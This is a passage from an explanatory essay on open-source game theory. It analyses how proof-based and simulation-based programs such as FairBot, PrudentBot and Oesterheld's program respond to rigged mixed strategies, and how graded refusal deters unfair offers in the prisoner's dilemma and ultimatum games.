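| Row rigs at 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Row rigs at 0.99 | 3.02 | 2.97 |
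| Both cooperate fully | 3 | 3 |
| Column rigs at 0.99 | 2.97 | 3.02 |
| Column rigs at 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| No deal | 1 | 1 |

Row first works out how Column would respond to a simple program that rigs at 0.4. Column would cooperate, since 1.2 is better than 1, so this policy has the highest payoff for Row, 4.2. Row then runs the sanity check, testing whether Column is certain to cooperate with Row itself. It isn't, because Column has reasoned the same way and also plans to rig at 0.4. Column's check fails for the same reason, so both fall back on defection and get 1.

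Even if 0.99 and 1 were the only values available, the agents would fail to agree. Each would try to gain 0.02 points over full cooperation and end up 2 points below it.

The algorithm's author had conceded this in a footnote to the first version. An agent running that version makes only the best deal its opponent would accept from a mask. If two such agents prefer different deals, both get nothing, even if each would have compromised with a mask. Rigging creates this difference in preferences in a game where both players would otherwise have settled on mutual cooperation.

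A participant in the thread suggested that if the best deal fails the sanity check, the agent should try the next one on its list, since a later deal may still pass and beat mutual defection. Suppose both agents do this in step. Row's two rigs fail, and so do Column's. The third deal on both lists is full cooperation, where the checks can succeed by Löb's theorem, and each agent then gets 3.

The two lists have the same outcome in the middle because the game is symmetric and both players rank that outcome in the same place. The couple choosing between boxing and ballet have no outcome that they rank equally. If they can also let a shared coin toss decide, that option gives each an expected payoff of 1.5 and comes second on both lists (own calculation).

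Going down the list also gives the other side a reason not to. Suppose Column's program tries only its favourite deal, rigging at 0.4, and defects if that fails. Row's program works through its own rigs, full cooperation and the 0.99 deal without success, then reaches the deal in which Column rigs at 0.4. That one passes, and Row accepts 1.2 while Column gets 4.2. If both programs stop after their favourite deal, each gets 1. Written as a choice between two kinds of program, the game looks like this (Row's payoff first, own calculations):

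| | Column goes down the list | Column stops early |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes down the list** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 4.2 |
| **Row stops early** | 4.2, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

According to the algorithm's designer, the agent has to balance two risks. It can settle too readily and miss the best deals it could get from clever, flexible opponents, or insist on the best deal and miss workable ones with opponents who really won't move.

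### Chicken, and defectors born or made

The last table has the payoff order of the game called Chicken, in which it is best to hold firm if the other player gives way, but best to give way if the other holds firm. A separate forum post used a plain version of Chicken to raise a paradox for TDT agents (the agent's payoff first):

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
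| **Agent defects** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The players can predict each other's strategies. Against an opponent who will defect whatever happens, a TDT agent should cooperate and take 1 instead of 0. But then a player does best against a TDT agent by committing to defect whatever happens, which brings 3. If both players reason this way, both get 0, the worst result in the table. The post's example was a country that demands tribute from a rival and threatens a war that would cost each side more than the tribute is worth. The rival would rather pay than fight, and the first country, knowing this, has committed itself not to back down.

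A commenter offered what they took to be the standard answer. A TDT agent that turns itself into a perfect defector is still different from an agent that was always one, and other TDT agents can treat the two differently. They give way to the agent that was always a defector, but fight the one that became a defector to profit from them. A TDT agent therefore gets 0 by turning itself into a defector and has no reason to do it. The commenter admitted that agents that were always defectors still do better than TDT agents.

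The answer requires the agent to know something that may not be in its opponent's program. A program consisting of the single instruction "defect" reads the same whether its author knew nothing about TDT agents or had studied them carefully. Masquerade can't tell these cases apart because it looks only at how a program would behave against various masks. Rigging raises the same problem. Masquerade can recognise a program that would raise its offer to a stricter opponent, but if Column's programmer predicted that Row would accept 0.99 and wrote that figure in as a fixed rule, the program looks hard-coded, even though the prediction makes its terms strategic.

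That possibility is hard to dismiss, because most programs have authors. One critic of the 2012 algorithm argued that the real game was between the programmers, and that submitting a program that was sure to run as written was already a binding commitment. On this view, most born defectors are leftovers, such as a rule written for another game, or accidents, such as faulty hardware. Row would need evidence about where a program came from to recognise them.

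Judging opponents by their history also conflicts with a principle that orthonormal credited to Yudkowsky, that another agent should care about your decisions and not the thinking behind them. Newcomb's predictor meets this standard. An agent that gives way to born defectors but fights made defectors violates it, because the two behave identically in every situation.

Another participant in the Chicken discussion thought that TDT needed precautions against exploiters, such as a commitment to defect against the defector even though giving way would yield a higher payoff in that one game. But a policy of refusing, always or only sometimes, has to treat other players differently from fixed parts of the world, such as a landslide, where refusing to give way gains nothing. A program that will never change its terms is much like a fixed part of the world.

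### The regret argument

The participant who named 99 percent rigging also used it to argue that an agent can't be satisfied with being a TDT agent. The argument runs as follows, with the payoffs used here:

1. When a TDT agent meets a hard-coded 99 percent rigger, it either accepts or refuses.
2. If TDT agents accept, a hard-coded rigger gets 3.02 from each of them. A TDT agent gets at most 3 from its own kind, because its attempts to rig them fail the sanity check. It therefore regrets that it can't rig other TDT agents.
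3. If a TDT agent refuses, it gets 1 from the rigger, where a program that simply cooperated would have got 2.97. It therefore regrets not being that program.
4. So whichever it does, a TDT agent with full information has a reason to regret being a TDT agent.

Regret mattered in this debate because Yudkowsky had used it against causal decision theory (CDT). In his example, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride to town for $100, payable on arrival. A traveller who follows CDT won't pay once safely in town, so the driver, who can see this, leaves the traveller in the desert. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that expected such problems and could rewrite itself would become one that regretted its "rationality" less. If TDT agents also have reason to wish they were something else, the same test counts against them.

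The participant first presented the conclusion as a refutation of Yudkowsky, then withdrew that part. On the corrected reading, Yudkowsky claimed that a TDT agent never regrets being given information. It was already obvious that a TDT agent can regret being a TDT agent, since the copy-matching program defects against it. In the abstract of his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky claims only that other agents would choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker on "a large class of problems".

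The retraction doesn't affect the first three steps, which show that no fixed answer to the 99 percent offer is best against every opponent. How much this matters depends on the opponents. In the second step, the algorithm's author replied that a TDT agent wouldn't necessarily prefer to be a hard-coded 99 percent rigger, because some stubborn agents defect against such riggers but cooperate with TDT agents. Compared with full cooperation, rigging at 0.99 gains 0.02 from each opponent who accepts and loses 2 with each one who refuses, so it does better only if fewer than about 1 percent of opponents refuse.

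The third step depends on how many riggers are really hard-coded. Suppose Row can't tell which kind it faces and must treat all riggers alike. The strategic ones will switch to full cooperation if they predict refusal, and the hard-coded ones won't. If a share *h* of the riggers is hard-coded, refusing brings Row 3 − 2*h* on average and accepting brings 3*q*. The two break-even points move with the size of the rig (own calculations):

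| Rigger's *q* | Rigging beats full cooperation if fewer than this share of opponents refuse | Refusing beats accepting if fewer than this share of riggers are hard-coded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 90% |

A responder has little reason to refuse a very small rig unless nearly every rigger is strategic, but a few stubborn opponents are enough to make such a rig unprofitable. A large rig can stay profitable despite many more refusals, but it gives the responder a much stronger reason to refuse.

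In the comments on the repaired algorithm, orthonormal tried to state which regrets should count against an agent. An agent has a regret if it would have done better with an extra instruction that applied only to its current opponent. FairBot, for example, has a regret against a program that always cooperates, because it would have done better with an instruction to defect. Orthonormal made an exception for opponents that punish an agent for how it treats third parties, since an instruction that avoids the punishment may make the agent do worse elsewhere. Orthonormal also excluded cases where agents miss a deal only because one of them searched too few proof systems, which a longer search would fix.

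Even with these exceptions, Masquerade fails the test. Orthonormal's counterexample was StupidBot, which cooperates with anyone it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. Masquerade cooperates with StupidBot and gets 3, but could have got 5 by defecting. Another commenter suspected, but had not checked, that every agent would do better against some opponent if it had a special instruction for that opponent, so no agent could be the best possible. Orthonormal thought some agent might still pass the test in the prisoner's dilemma with deterministic actions, but expected none to pass in games with an element of bargaining, because those games leave too much room for each side to outdo the other. Allowing rigged strategies adds an element of bargaining to the prisoner's dilemma.

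## Predicting an opponent that randomises

Until now, Row has known Column's odds exactly. Suppose instead that Row has to predict Column, which rigs at *q* = 0.51 and tosses its coin before either player moves. Row might still learn the odds, but it might instead learn only Column's more likely action, which is less useful, or the result of the toss, which is more useful.

### Odds, likely actions and coin results

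If Row knows the odds, it expects 1.53 from accepting and 1 from refusing. It can also tell this offer apart from an offer of full cooperation, so it can insist on the better one.

If Row knows only Column's more likely action, it predicts that Column will cooperate if Row cooperates and defect if Row defects, so it expects 3 from cooperating. If Column actually reciprocates cooperation with probability 0.51, Row gets 1.53 on average and Column gets 3.98. Insisting on full cooperation doesn't help, because Row can't distinguish a probability of 0.51 from a probability of 1. With these payoffs Row still does better than under mutual defection, since it breaks even at a probability of 1/3 and predicts defection for anything below 1/2. In a game with a break-even point above 1/2, the same predictor would accept deals that leave it worse off than mutual defection.

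If Row knows how the coin has landed, it can cooperate when Column is going to cooperate and defect when Column isn't. If Column's program reacts to Row's actual move, both players then get 3 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2*q*, or 2.02 at *q* = 0.51. Column's payoff now rises with *q*, so it does best to cooperate fully. But Column can instead react to Row's program, and defect unless that program would cooperate however the coin landed. Row then gets 3*q* if it cooperates regardless of the coin and at most 1 if its move depends on the coin, so knowing the result doesn't help Row (own calculations).

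A participant in the rigging thread had always assumed that an agent could also beat Newcomb's predictor by taking one box with probability 0.51. If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is the more likely choice, this agent always finds $1 million there and collects the extra $1,000 49 percent of the time. It averages $1,000,490, which is $490 more than an agent that always takes one box. Another participant preferred a version in which the predictor puts in $1 million multiplied by the predicted probability of one-boxing. The mixing agent then finds only $510,000 in the opaque box. Each percentage point of two-boxing adds $10 on average but reduces the amount in the opaque box by $10,000, so the agent does best to always take one box (own calculations).

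In the dilemma, the corresponding fix would be a program that cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. The best-known programs of this kind were first designed for opponents that don't randomise.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave a full formal treatment of FairBot, the proof-searching program that orthonormal used as a mask. Two FairBots cooperate by the Löb argument, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. The two programs cooperate even if they are written in different languages or search for proofs in different formal systems.

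FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because it couldn't cooperate with itself otherwise. It also needs to consider how the opponent plays against a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program of this general type considers only how the opponent plays against that program itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

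They defend defecting against CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could have mutated into a form that put them in hospital but didn't, so it has technically cooperated. Yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if no opponent ever defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot both qualify, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. Between deterministic programs, this guarantee is equivalent to orthonormal's. But it covers only deterministic programs, because each agent in the paper is a formula of arithmetic that cooperates if the formula is true and defects if it is false. No such agent can cooperate with 99 percent probability. Barasz and colleagues listed probabilistic reasoning among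 their open problems, and expected mixed strategies to bring in all the complexities of bargaining games, along with new ones.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* describes a simple way to let such programs reason about chance, which is to treat a randomising program as a deterministic one that also reads a string of random bits. A 99 percent rigger then cooperates on most strings and defects on the rest. If FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent cooperates on every string, it won't find a proof, so it defects and gets 1. It defects against all riggers, including hard-coded ones that will never cooperate more often.

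FairBot could instead require only a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.95. A rigger that reads this program will cooperate with probability exactly 0.95, which gives FairBot 2.85 and the rigger 3.10. If the rigger also decides by searching for proofs, Löb's theorem allows this outcome through the same circular argument that lets two FairBots cooperate (own reasoning).

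### Copying a probability

In the forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Scott Garrabrant tried to rebuild FairBot and PrudentBot with predictions in place of proofs. NicerBot, an earlier attempt, predicts the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability, by an amount *e*. Garrabrant objected that NicerBot isn't a best response to itself, that it has no obvious extension to something like PrudentBot, and that it doesn't seem to come from a general decision theory. The first fault lets opponents exploit it. With *e* = 0.01, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 99 percent of the time. That opponent gets 3.02 on average, the most anyone can get against NicerBot (own calculation).

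In Garrabrant's set-up, each player receives a single sample of the other's move, C or D, drawn with the other player's true probabilities. The sample comes with the prediction that the other player received, and so on, so the whole prediction is a string of letters. ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if the string is empty and otherwise copies its first letter. It always cooperates with itself and is never more likely to cooperate than its opponent is. ProbabilisticPrudentBot has extra rules for short strings, which make it defect against CooperateBot while still cooperating with itself and with ProbabilisticFairBot.

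Garrabrant calls both programs unexploitable because neither can cooperate more often than its opponent. A program that meets this standard can't accept any rigged deal, because accepting means cooperating for certain while the rigger cooperates only with probability *q*.

Suppose ProbabilisticFairBot meets a rigger that also copies its prediction, but cooperates only with probability *q* when it predicts C. If ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates with probability *p*, the rigger cooperates with probability *qp*. Exact matching requires *p* = *qp*, so *p* must be 0 for any *q* below 1. Both players therefore defect and get 1. The outcome is the same with ProbabilisticPrudentBot, because it can't cooperate more often than the rigger either (own calculations).

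Cooperation collapses because each player copies the other's previous letter, so once the rigger's coin comes up "defect", both play D from then on. At *q* = 0.99 there is about an even chance that this happens within the rigger's first 69 turns (own calculation), and because the string has no end, it eventually happens with probability 1. If *q* is exactly 1, every value of *p* satisfies the equation, and the rule for an empty string selects full cooperation.

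Exact matching is therefore a very strong deterrent, because a program that deliberately rigs its strategy to gain 0.02 loses 2 instead. But an honest program whose faulty hardware misfires once in a hundred copies causes the same collapse, and both sides lose 2.

Garrabrant called the post very hand-wavy, and a commenter doubted that the set-up was realistic, because real agents have no oracle and would have to work out the predictions themselves. They would also have to guard against a player that behaves well on every finite string but defects on the infinite one. The commenter thought the agents would need a Löb-style proof that both sides were following the framework, in which case they could use that kind of proof to cooperate directly.

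### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that needs neither an oracle nor proofs. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This is close to NicerBot, with a simulation in place of the oracle. Without the chance of cooperating outright, two copies would keep simulating each other and never finish. When two copies meet at *e* = 0.01, each starts a chain of simulations that averages 100 runs including the first, so the match averages 200 (own calculation). Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

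Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe simulation and proof as two sides of one coin, because a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. This is true of a deterministic program, but a run of a randomising program shows only one of its possible outcomes. A program that cooperates with 99 percent probability has about a 5 percent chance of cooperating in 299 runs in a row (own calculation), and no number of runs can prove that a randomising program will always cooperate.

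Oesterheld's program doesn't need to know the odds, because copying single runs reproduces them. Against an opponent that cooperates with a fixed probability *c*, it cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*. The opponent then expects

1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*c* − (1 − *e*)*c*²,

which is highest at *c* = 1 as long as *e* is no more than 1/3 (own calculation). Within that limit, no opponent can get more than 3, however it mixes. (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of 2/3, for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.)

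Now suppose the opponent is a rigger that simulates too. It runs Oesterheld's program, and if that run cooperates, the rigger cooperates with probability *q*. Otherwise it defects. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with a probability *p* that satisfies *p* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*qp*, so

*p* = *e* / (1 − (1 − *e*)*q*).

Each chain of simulations ends in one of two ways. Either Oesterheld's program cooperates outright, and the cooperation passes back up the chain, or the rigger's coin says "defect", and the defection does. At *e* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.99 the two endings are about equally likely, so both players cooperate about half the time and the rigger gets 2.26 instead of 3. Other values give these results (own calculations):

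| Outright cooperation *e* | Rigger's *q* | Oesterheld's program cooperates | Oesterheld's program gets | Rigger gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50% | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 92% | 2.88 | 2.93 |
| 1/3 | 0.99 | 98% | 2.95 | just under 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 18% | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.38 | 2.63 |

The rigger never gets more than 3, so it gains nothing by rigging. But if the program's author chooses a small *e*, the program punishes a 1 percent fault almost as severely as a deliberate rig. A larger *e* reduces the punishment for small faults, but the program then loses more to defectors. Against DefectBot it gets 1 − *e*, which is 0.99 for the smallest *e* in the table and 0.67 for the largest.

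In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld left open how much to punish a 95 percent cooperator. His own program treats two kinds very differently. At *e* = 0.01 it cooperates about 95 percent of the time with a blind 95 percent mixture, but only about 17 percent of the time with a rigger that simulates it and copies its cooperation 95 percent of the time (own calculations). The difference comes from feedback, since the rigger also copies every defection that it causes in the program.

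*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that Oesterheld's simulating program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The original PrudentBot would defect against Oesterheld's program, because its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The paper therefore changes the test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some set probability. If that probability is no higher than 1 − *e*, the modified PrudentBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate.

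### Private and shared coins

Oesterheld's design can't easily handle more than two players, because each run would have to simulate several others and the number of runs could grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by having each program draw a "time step" from a sequence of random numbers. If a program draws the first step, it acts immediately. If it draws a later step, it simulates all the programs at every earlier step by giving them a shortened copy of the sequence, then responds to the whole history. The simulated programs can't detect that they are being simulated.

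How well this works depends on who can see the random numbers. If all the programs read the same sequence, they can support any payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player more than the others could limit it to. They can also check whether an opponent used private random numbers, and punish it for that alone. They can therefore catch a rigger with a private 99 percent coin even in runs where the coin lands on "cooperate".

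If each program has only its own private sequence, a player can toss one private coin and use the result at every step. When such a player deviates with some probability, the others detect it at most that often. They also detect it at the wrong times, because their simulations use different tosses from the real game. In the paper's example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two defectors can take 14 each, leaving nothing for the others. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third one does. If the first pirate defects with probability 0.75, the other two can punish him only about that often, and they do so independently, so sometimes only one hires a lawyer, which doesn't stop a defector. Whatever punishment they choose, the first pirate averages at least 10.66, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

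In the running dilemma, private coins are enough to make defection unprofitable. If Column defects with some probability and Row defects independently at the same rate, Column's average payoff falls below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. This depends on the payoffs, because a lone defector and its victim get a total of 5, less than the 6 that two cooperators get. If a lone defector got 7, Column could defect one time in six and average 3.08, even with Row defecting independently at the same rate (own calculations).

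Better detection can support unfair deals as well as fair ones. In another example from the paper, a player holding $3 can keep it or send it to a second player. Sending the money doubles it, and the second player then returns either $4 or $2. The newer programs have an equilibrium in which the first player sends the money and the second returns each amount about half the time. The first player gets back about $3 on average, barely more than by keeping the money, so this closely resembles a rigged mixed strategy. Oesterheld's original program can't support such an equilibrium, because it observes only one earlier move and can't enforce a mixture. Rigging is also possible with shared random numbers. In the running dilemma, they can support payoffs of 1.02 for the responder and 4.32 for the rigger (own calculation).

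### Paying to learn the odds

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, asked what happens when only one player can simulate the other and has to pay for it. Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
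| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob's robot would defect, so Alice would walk out. Suppose she can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn what it will do, including the result of any coin it tosses. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates 80 percent of the time and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bob sends a defecting robot 2 percent of the time. Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000 (own calculations), so both do better than without simulation.

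If Alice can learn only the probability that the robot cooperates, the gains disappear. Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates and sees that Alice would still trust one that cooperates 99 percent of the time. He can keep lowering the probability to 85 percent, where her expected profit just covers the cost of simulating. Once she has paid that cost, he can go down almost to 83.3 percent, where trusting is still slightly better for her than walking out. Alice foresees this and doesn't pay to simulate. She also can't trust blindly, since Bob would then send a defecting robot. The only equilibrium is for her to walk out, so Bob's incentive to lower the probability loses him the deal. Predicting only the robot's more likely action would be even worse, because Alice would trust a robot that cooperates 51 percent of the time and lose 38.8 on average (own calculation).

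Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this negative result. If the simulated player sees the other player's move before acting, paying to learn the simulated player's odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without simulation. The simulated player can make all but one of the other player's options as unattractive as possible, then worsen the terms of the remaining one until the other player gets no more than it could guarantee itself. The result applies to a rigger because its cooperation depends on what the responder does.

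Learning the odds does help if Alice has a good middle option that the robot can't tell apart from full trust. Suppose she can lend through a safer but more heavily taxed arrangement, which pays each of them 10 if the robot cooperates and costs her only 25 if it defects. Bob can no longer lower the robot's chance of cooperating to 83 percent, because below about 88 percent Alice would switch to the safer arrangement and he would earn much less. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates 88 percent of the time and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes uses the safer arrangement without simulating. At a simulation cost of 2, she averages about 3.4 and he averages about 17.2 (own calculations).

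Learning the odds can also help when players have to both trust each other and agree on which of several deals to make. In some games it is better than learning the actual choice. If Bob keeps his profits behind a randomly chosen password, a simulation that reveals his random choices also reveals the password, so he won't deal with Alice. A simulation that shows only the odds leaves the password safe. Deciding whether simulation helps is NP-hard for games in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

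All these results assume that Alice plays her best reply to whatever she learns. She therefore can't walk out on a 99 percent robot to make Bob send a better one. Every step of Bob's move from 100 percent down to 83 depends on this restriction.

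## Refusing unfair deals, wholly or with some probability

A responder who sometimes turns down deals that would leave it better off gives the other side a reason to offer more, unlike Alice, who always took the best option open to her. The simplest such policy is to always refuse unfair deals, which is the strict policy that earned Row a payoff of 3 against the strategic rigger. Against a hard-coded 0.99 rigger, the same policy leaves Row 1.97 worse off than accepting would, even though the deal it refuses pays only 0.03 less than full cooperation.

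### Narrow compliance and its free riders

The philosopher David Gauthier defended refusing unfair deals in *Morals by Agreement*, a book that tries to derive moral constraints from self-interest. Koons (1994) sets out the argument in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. A *broadly compliant* person joins any cooperative scheme that leaves them better off than if nobody cooperated, while a *narrowly compliant* person joins only if the scheme gives them at least a fair share. Gauthier prefers narrow compliance because if everyone accepts any gain, it pays to cooperate only in return for most of the benefit, and the broadly compliant end up with almost nothing. Nobody gains by making such demands among narrow compliers.

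Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that one person's refusals hardly change how many people demand the larger share, so each individual does better by accepting unfair deals too, while other people's refusals keep most offers fair. Koons shows that this choice is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two people get 2 each if both are narrowly compliant (accepting only fair deals) and 1 each if both are broadly compliant (accepting unfair deals too). If they differ, the broad complier gets 3 and the narrow one gets 0.

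The objection applies fully when a rigger makes the same offer to many responders. It is weaker when the rigger can read Row's program and tailor its offer to that program alone, because Row's policy then determines what Row is offered.

Koons proposes refusing the free riders too. Under *recursively narrow compliance*, a person cooperates only if they get a fair share and all their partners have this same disposition. To avoid circularity, he defines it in levels. Level 0 is Gauthier's narrow compliance, and at each higher level a person deals only with partners who meet the standard of the level below. The full disposition meets the standard at every level. In the revised example, two narrow compliers get 3 each and two broad compliers get 2 each. When a narrow complier meets a broad one, the broad one gets 1 and the narrow one 0, so a narrow complier whose partner is also narrow no longer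 gains by switching. Stopping at level 1 isn't enough, because people at level 0 can then benefit from the punishment of broad compliers without helping to carry it out.

A program could apply this test by checking how its opponent treats other programs, as PrudentBot does. But it would then refuse even a full 3 from an honest opponent if that opponent would accept rigged offers from others.

### Deals that leave both sides worse off

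In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed a kind of refusal that sacrifices less payoff. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between programs that know each other's code. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The total payoffs, with the responder's first, are (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect.

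Suppose the opponent will cooperate in three of the four rounds, but only if the responder cooperates in all four. The payoffs are (9, 14) if the responder accepts, and the opponent defects in every round if it refuses. This is a rigged strategy with *q* = 0.75, except that it uses a fixed share of the rounds instead of chance. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that the responder should refuse. If the responder would accept, anyone who can read its code will offer (9, 14) and never (12, 12).

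A player's *fair point* is the outcome it treats as the fair division of the gains from cooperation, here (12, 12). Yudkowsky's rule is that a player should do worse than at its fair point only if the other side also does worse than at that point. If bargaining fails, the same rule applies with the Nash equilibrium in place of the fair point, which rules out giving in to blackmail.

The rule leaves room for compromise. Suppose the other side honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. Accepting that would give others a reason to claim similar beliefs. But the responder can safely accept (10, 11), because the other side then gets 11 where it could have had 12. The other side can accept it for the same reason, since the responder gets less than the 11 it would have had at the other side's fair point. Both do better than 8. (The payoffs don't quite allow (11, 13), because when one player gets 11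 the other can get at most 12.67, by own calculation. The argument doesn't depend on this.)

Yudkowsky suggests that each player prepare a list of compromises, each worse for both sides than the one before, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). If neither side's idea of fairness is too extreme, the two lists should meet somewhere. If they don't, both players fall back on the equilibrium. The Masquerade agents that worked down a list were exploitable because an opponent could hold out for its favourite deal at the bottom of the list. On Yudkowsky's list, each deal is worse for the opponent than the one before, so the opponent gains nothing by holding out.

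A penalty for an unfair offer has to leave the other side worse off even after they turn to their alternatives. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer asks for an unfairly low price on paperclips. Selling the buyer only half the quantity at that price is no penalty if the shop next door will sell them the other half on the same terms.

### Graded refusal

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested using chance to produce such compromises. A player who thinks (12, 12) is fair can accept (11, 13) with a probability of 80 percent and otherwise fall back on (8, 8). The other side then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal, and the player expects 10.4. With any lower probability, the other side does worse by making the unfair offer. Accepting an unfair offer with a probability low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it is called *graded refusal*.

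In the running dilemma, take 3 each as Row's fair point. A rigger gets 5 − 2*q* if Row accepts and 1 if Row refuses, assuming that a refusal leads both to defect. If Row accepts with probability *a*, the rigger expects

1 + *a*(4 − 2*q*),

which is less than 3 as long as *a* is below 1/(2 − *q*). The table shows what happens at that limit, where the rigger gets 3. In practice Row accepts slightly less often, and both get slightly less (own calculations).

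| Rigger's *q* | Row accepts with probability just below | Row gets by graded refusal | Row gets by always accepting | Row gets by always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 2.55 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 1 |
| just above 1/3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a hard-coded rigger, graded refusal lowers Row's payoff by at most about 0.25 compared with accepting. The loss is largest when *q* is about 0.71 (own calculation). Flat refusal can lower Row's payoff by almost 2.

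Graded refusal makes it much less important for Row to know what kind of rigger it faces. Suppose again that strategic riggers switch to full cooperation when rigging doesn't pay, and hard-coded ones never switch. At *q* = 0.99, flat refusal beats accepting only if fewer than 1.5 percent of riggers are hard-coded, while graded refusal beats accepting if fewer than about 61 percent are. At *q* = 0.5, the limit is 75 percent for flat refusal and 90 percent for graded refusal, and at *q* = 0.4 it is 90 and 96 percent (own calculations). An honest program whose hardware misfires once in a hundred games also fares much better under graded refusal, because Row cooperates with it 99 percent of the time, whereas exact matching can end in mutual defection.

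The free-rider problem also shrinks. A responder whose own policy doesn't affect the offers it gets still gains by accepting everything, but at *q* = 0.99 it gains only 0.02 per game instead of 1.97.

The calculation depends on how the rigger responds to a possible refusal. Some riggers cooperate only with a program that is certain to cooperate. If Row submits a program that cooperates with probability 0.99, such a rigger defects, so Row gets 0.01 and the rigger gets 4.96 (own calculation). To avoid this, Row has to make the random draw first, then submit a program that is certain either to accept or to refuse.

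Row also needs to know the rigger's payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays *R*, mutual defection *P* and defecting alone *T*, the limit on *a* is

(*R* − *P*) / (*qR* + (1 − *q*)*T* − *P*).

With the 2009 commenter's payoffs, where a lone defector gets 6 and two cooperators get 5 each, Row can accept an offer of 0.5 up to 89 percent of the time. The rigger has little to gain in that game, so a small chance of refusal deters it. But if Row sets its acceptance rate using the running payoffs and a lone defector actually gets 7, accepting 0.5 two-thirds of the time leaves the rigger with an average of 3.67, so it still gains by rigging (own calculations).

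A second responder can make the deterrent fail, as the second paperclip shop does. Suppose a rigger offering 0.5 can try another responder after a refusal, and only the last game it plays counts. If both responders accept two-thirds of the time, the rigger gets a deal eight times in nine and averages 3.67. Each would have to accept less than about 42 percent of the time to make rigging unprofitable (own calculations).

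### Ultimatums and threats

A later forum post applied graded refusal to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. A responder who thinks $5 each is fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6, and an offer of $1 with a probability just under 5/9. Either way, the proposer averages just under $5. The post took the idea from a work of fiction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, in which children learn this rule for dividing sweets.

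The children also make the margin below the limit larger for greedier offers. Otherwise, a proposer who is going to ask for too much anyway would have no reason to ask for less. The same is true of riggers. If Row always accepts with a probability one-thousandth below the limit, a rigger loses almost nothing by choosing 0.4 instead of 0.99, while Row loses 1.8.

The responder ignores how the proposer came to make an offer, so it treats a proposer who has committed to offering $4 whatever happens the same as one who might have offered more. Unlike the earlier answer to the Chicken paradox, graded refusal therefore doesn't have to distinguish agents that were always defectors from those that became defectors.

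The commenter who gave that answer later improved it. Instead of always fighting a made defector, the agent can give way with a probability just under 2/3. The defector gets 3 when the agent gives way and 0 when the agent fights, so the defector averages just under 2, which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation. The agent averages just under 2/3, instead of the 0 it would get by always fighting.

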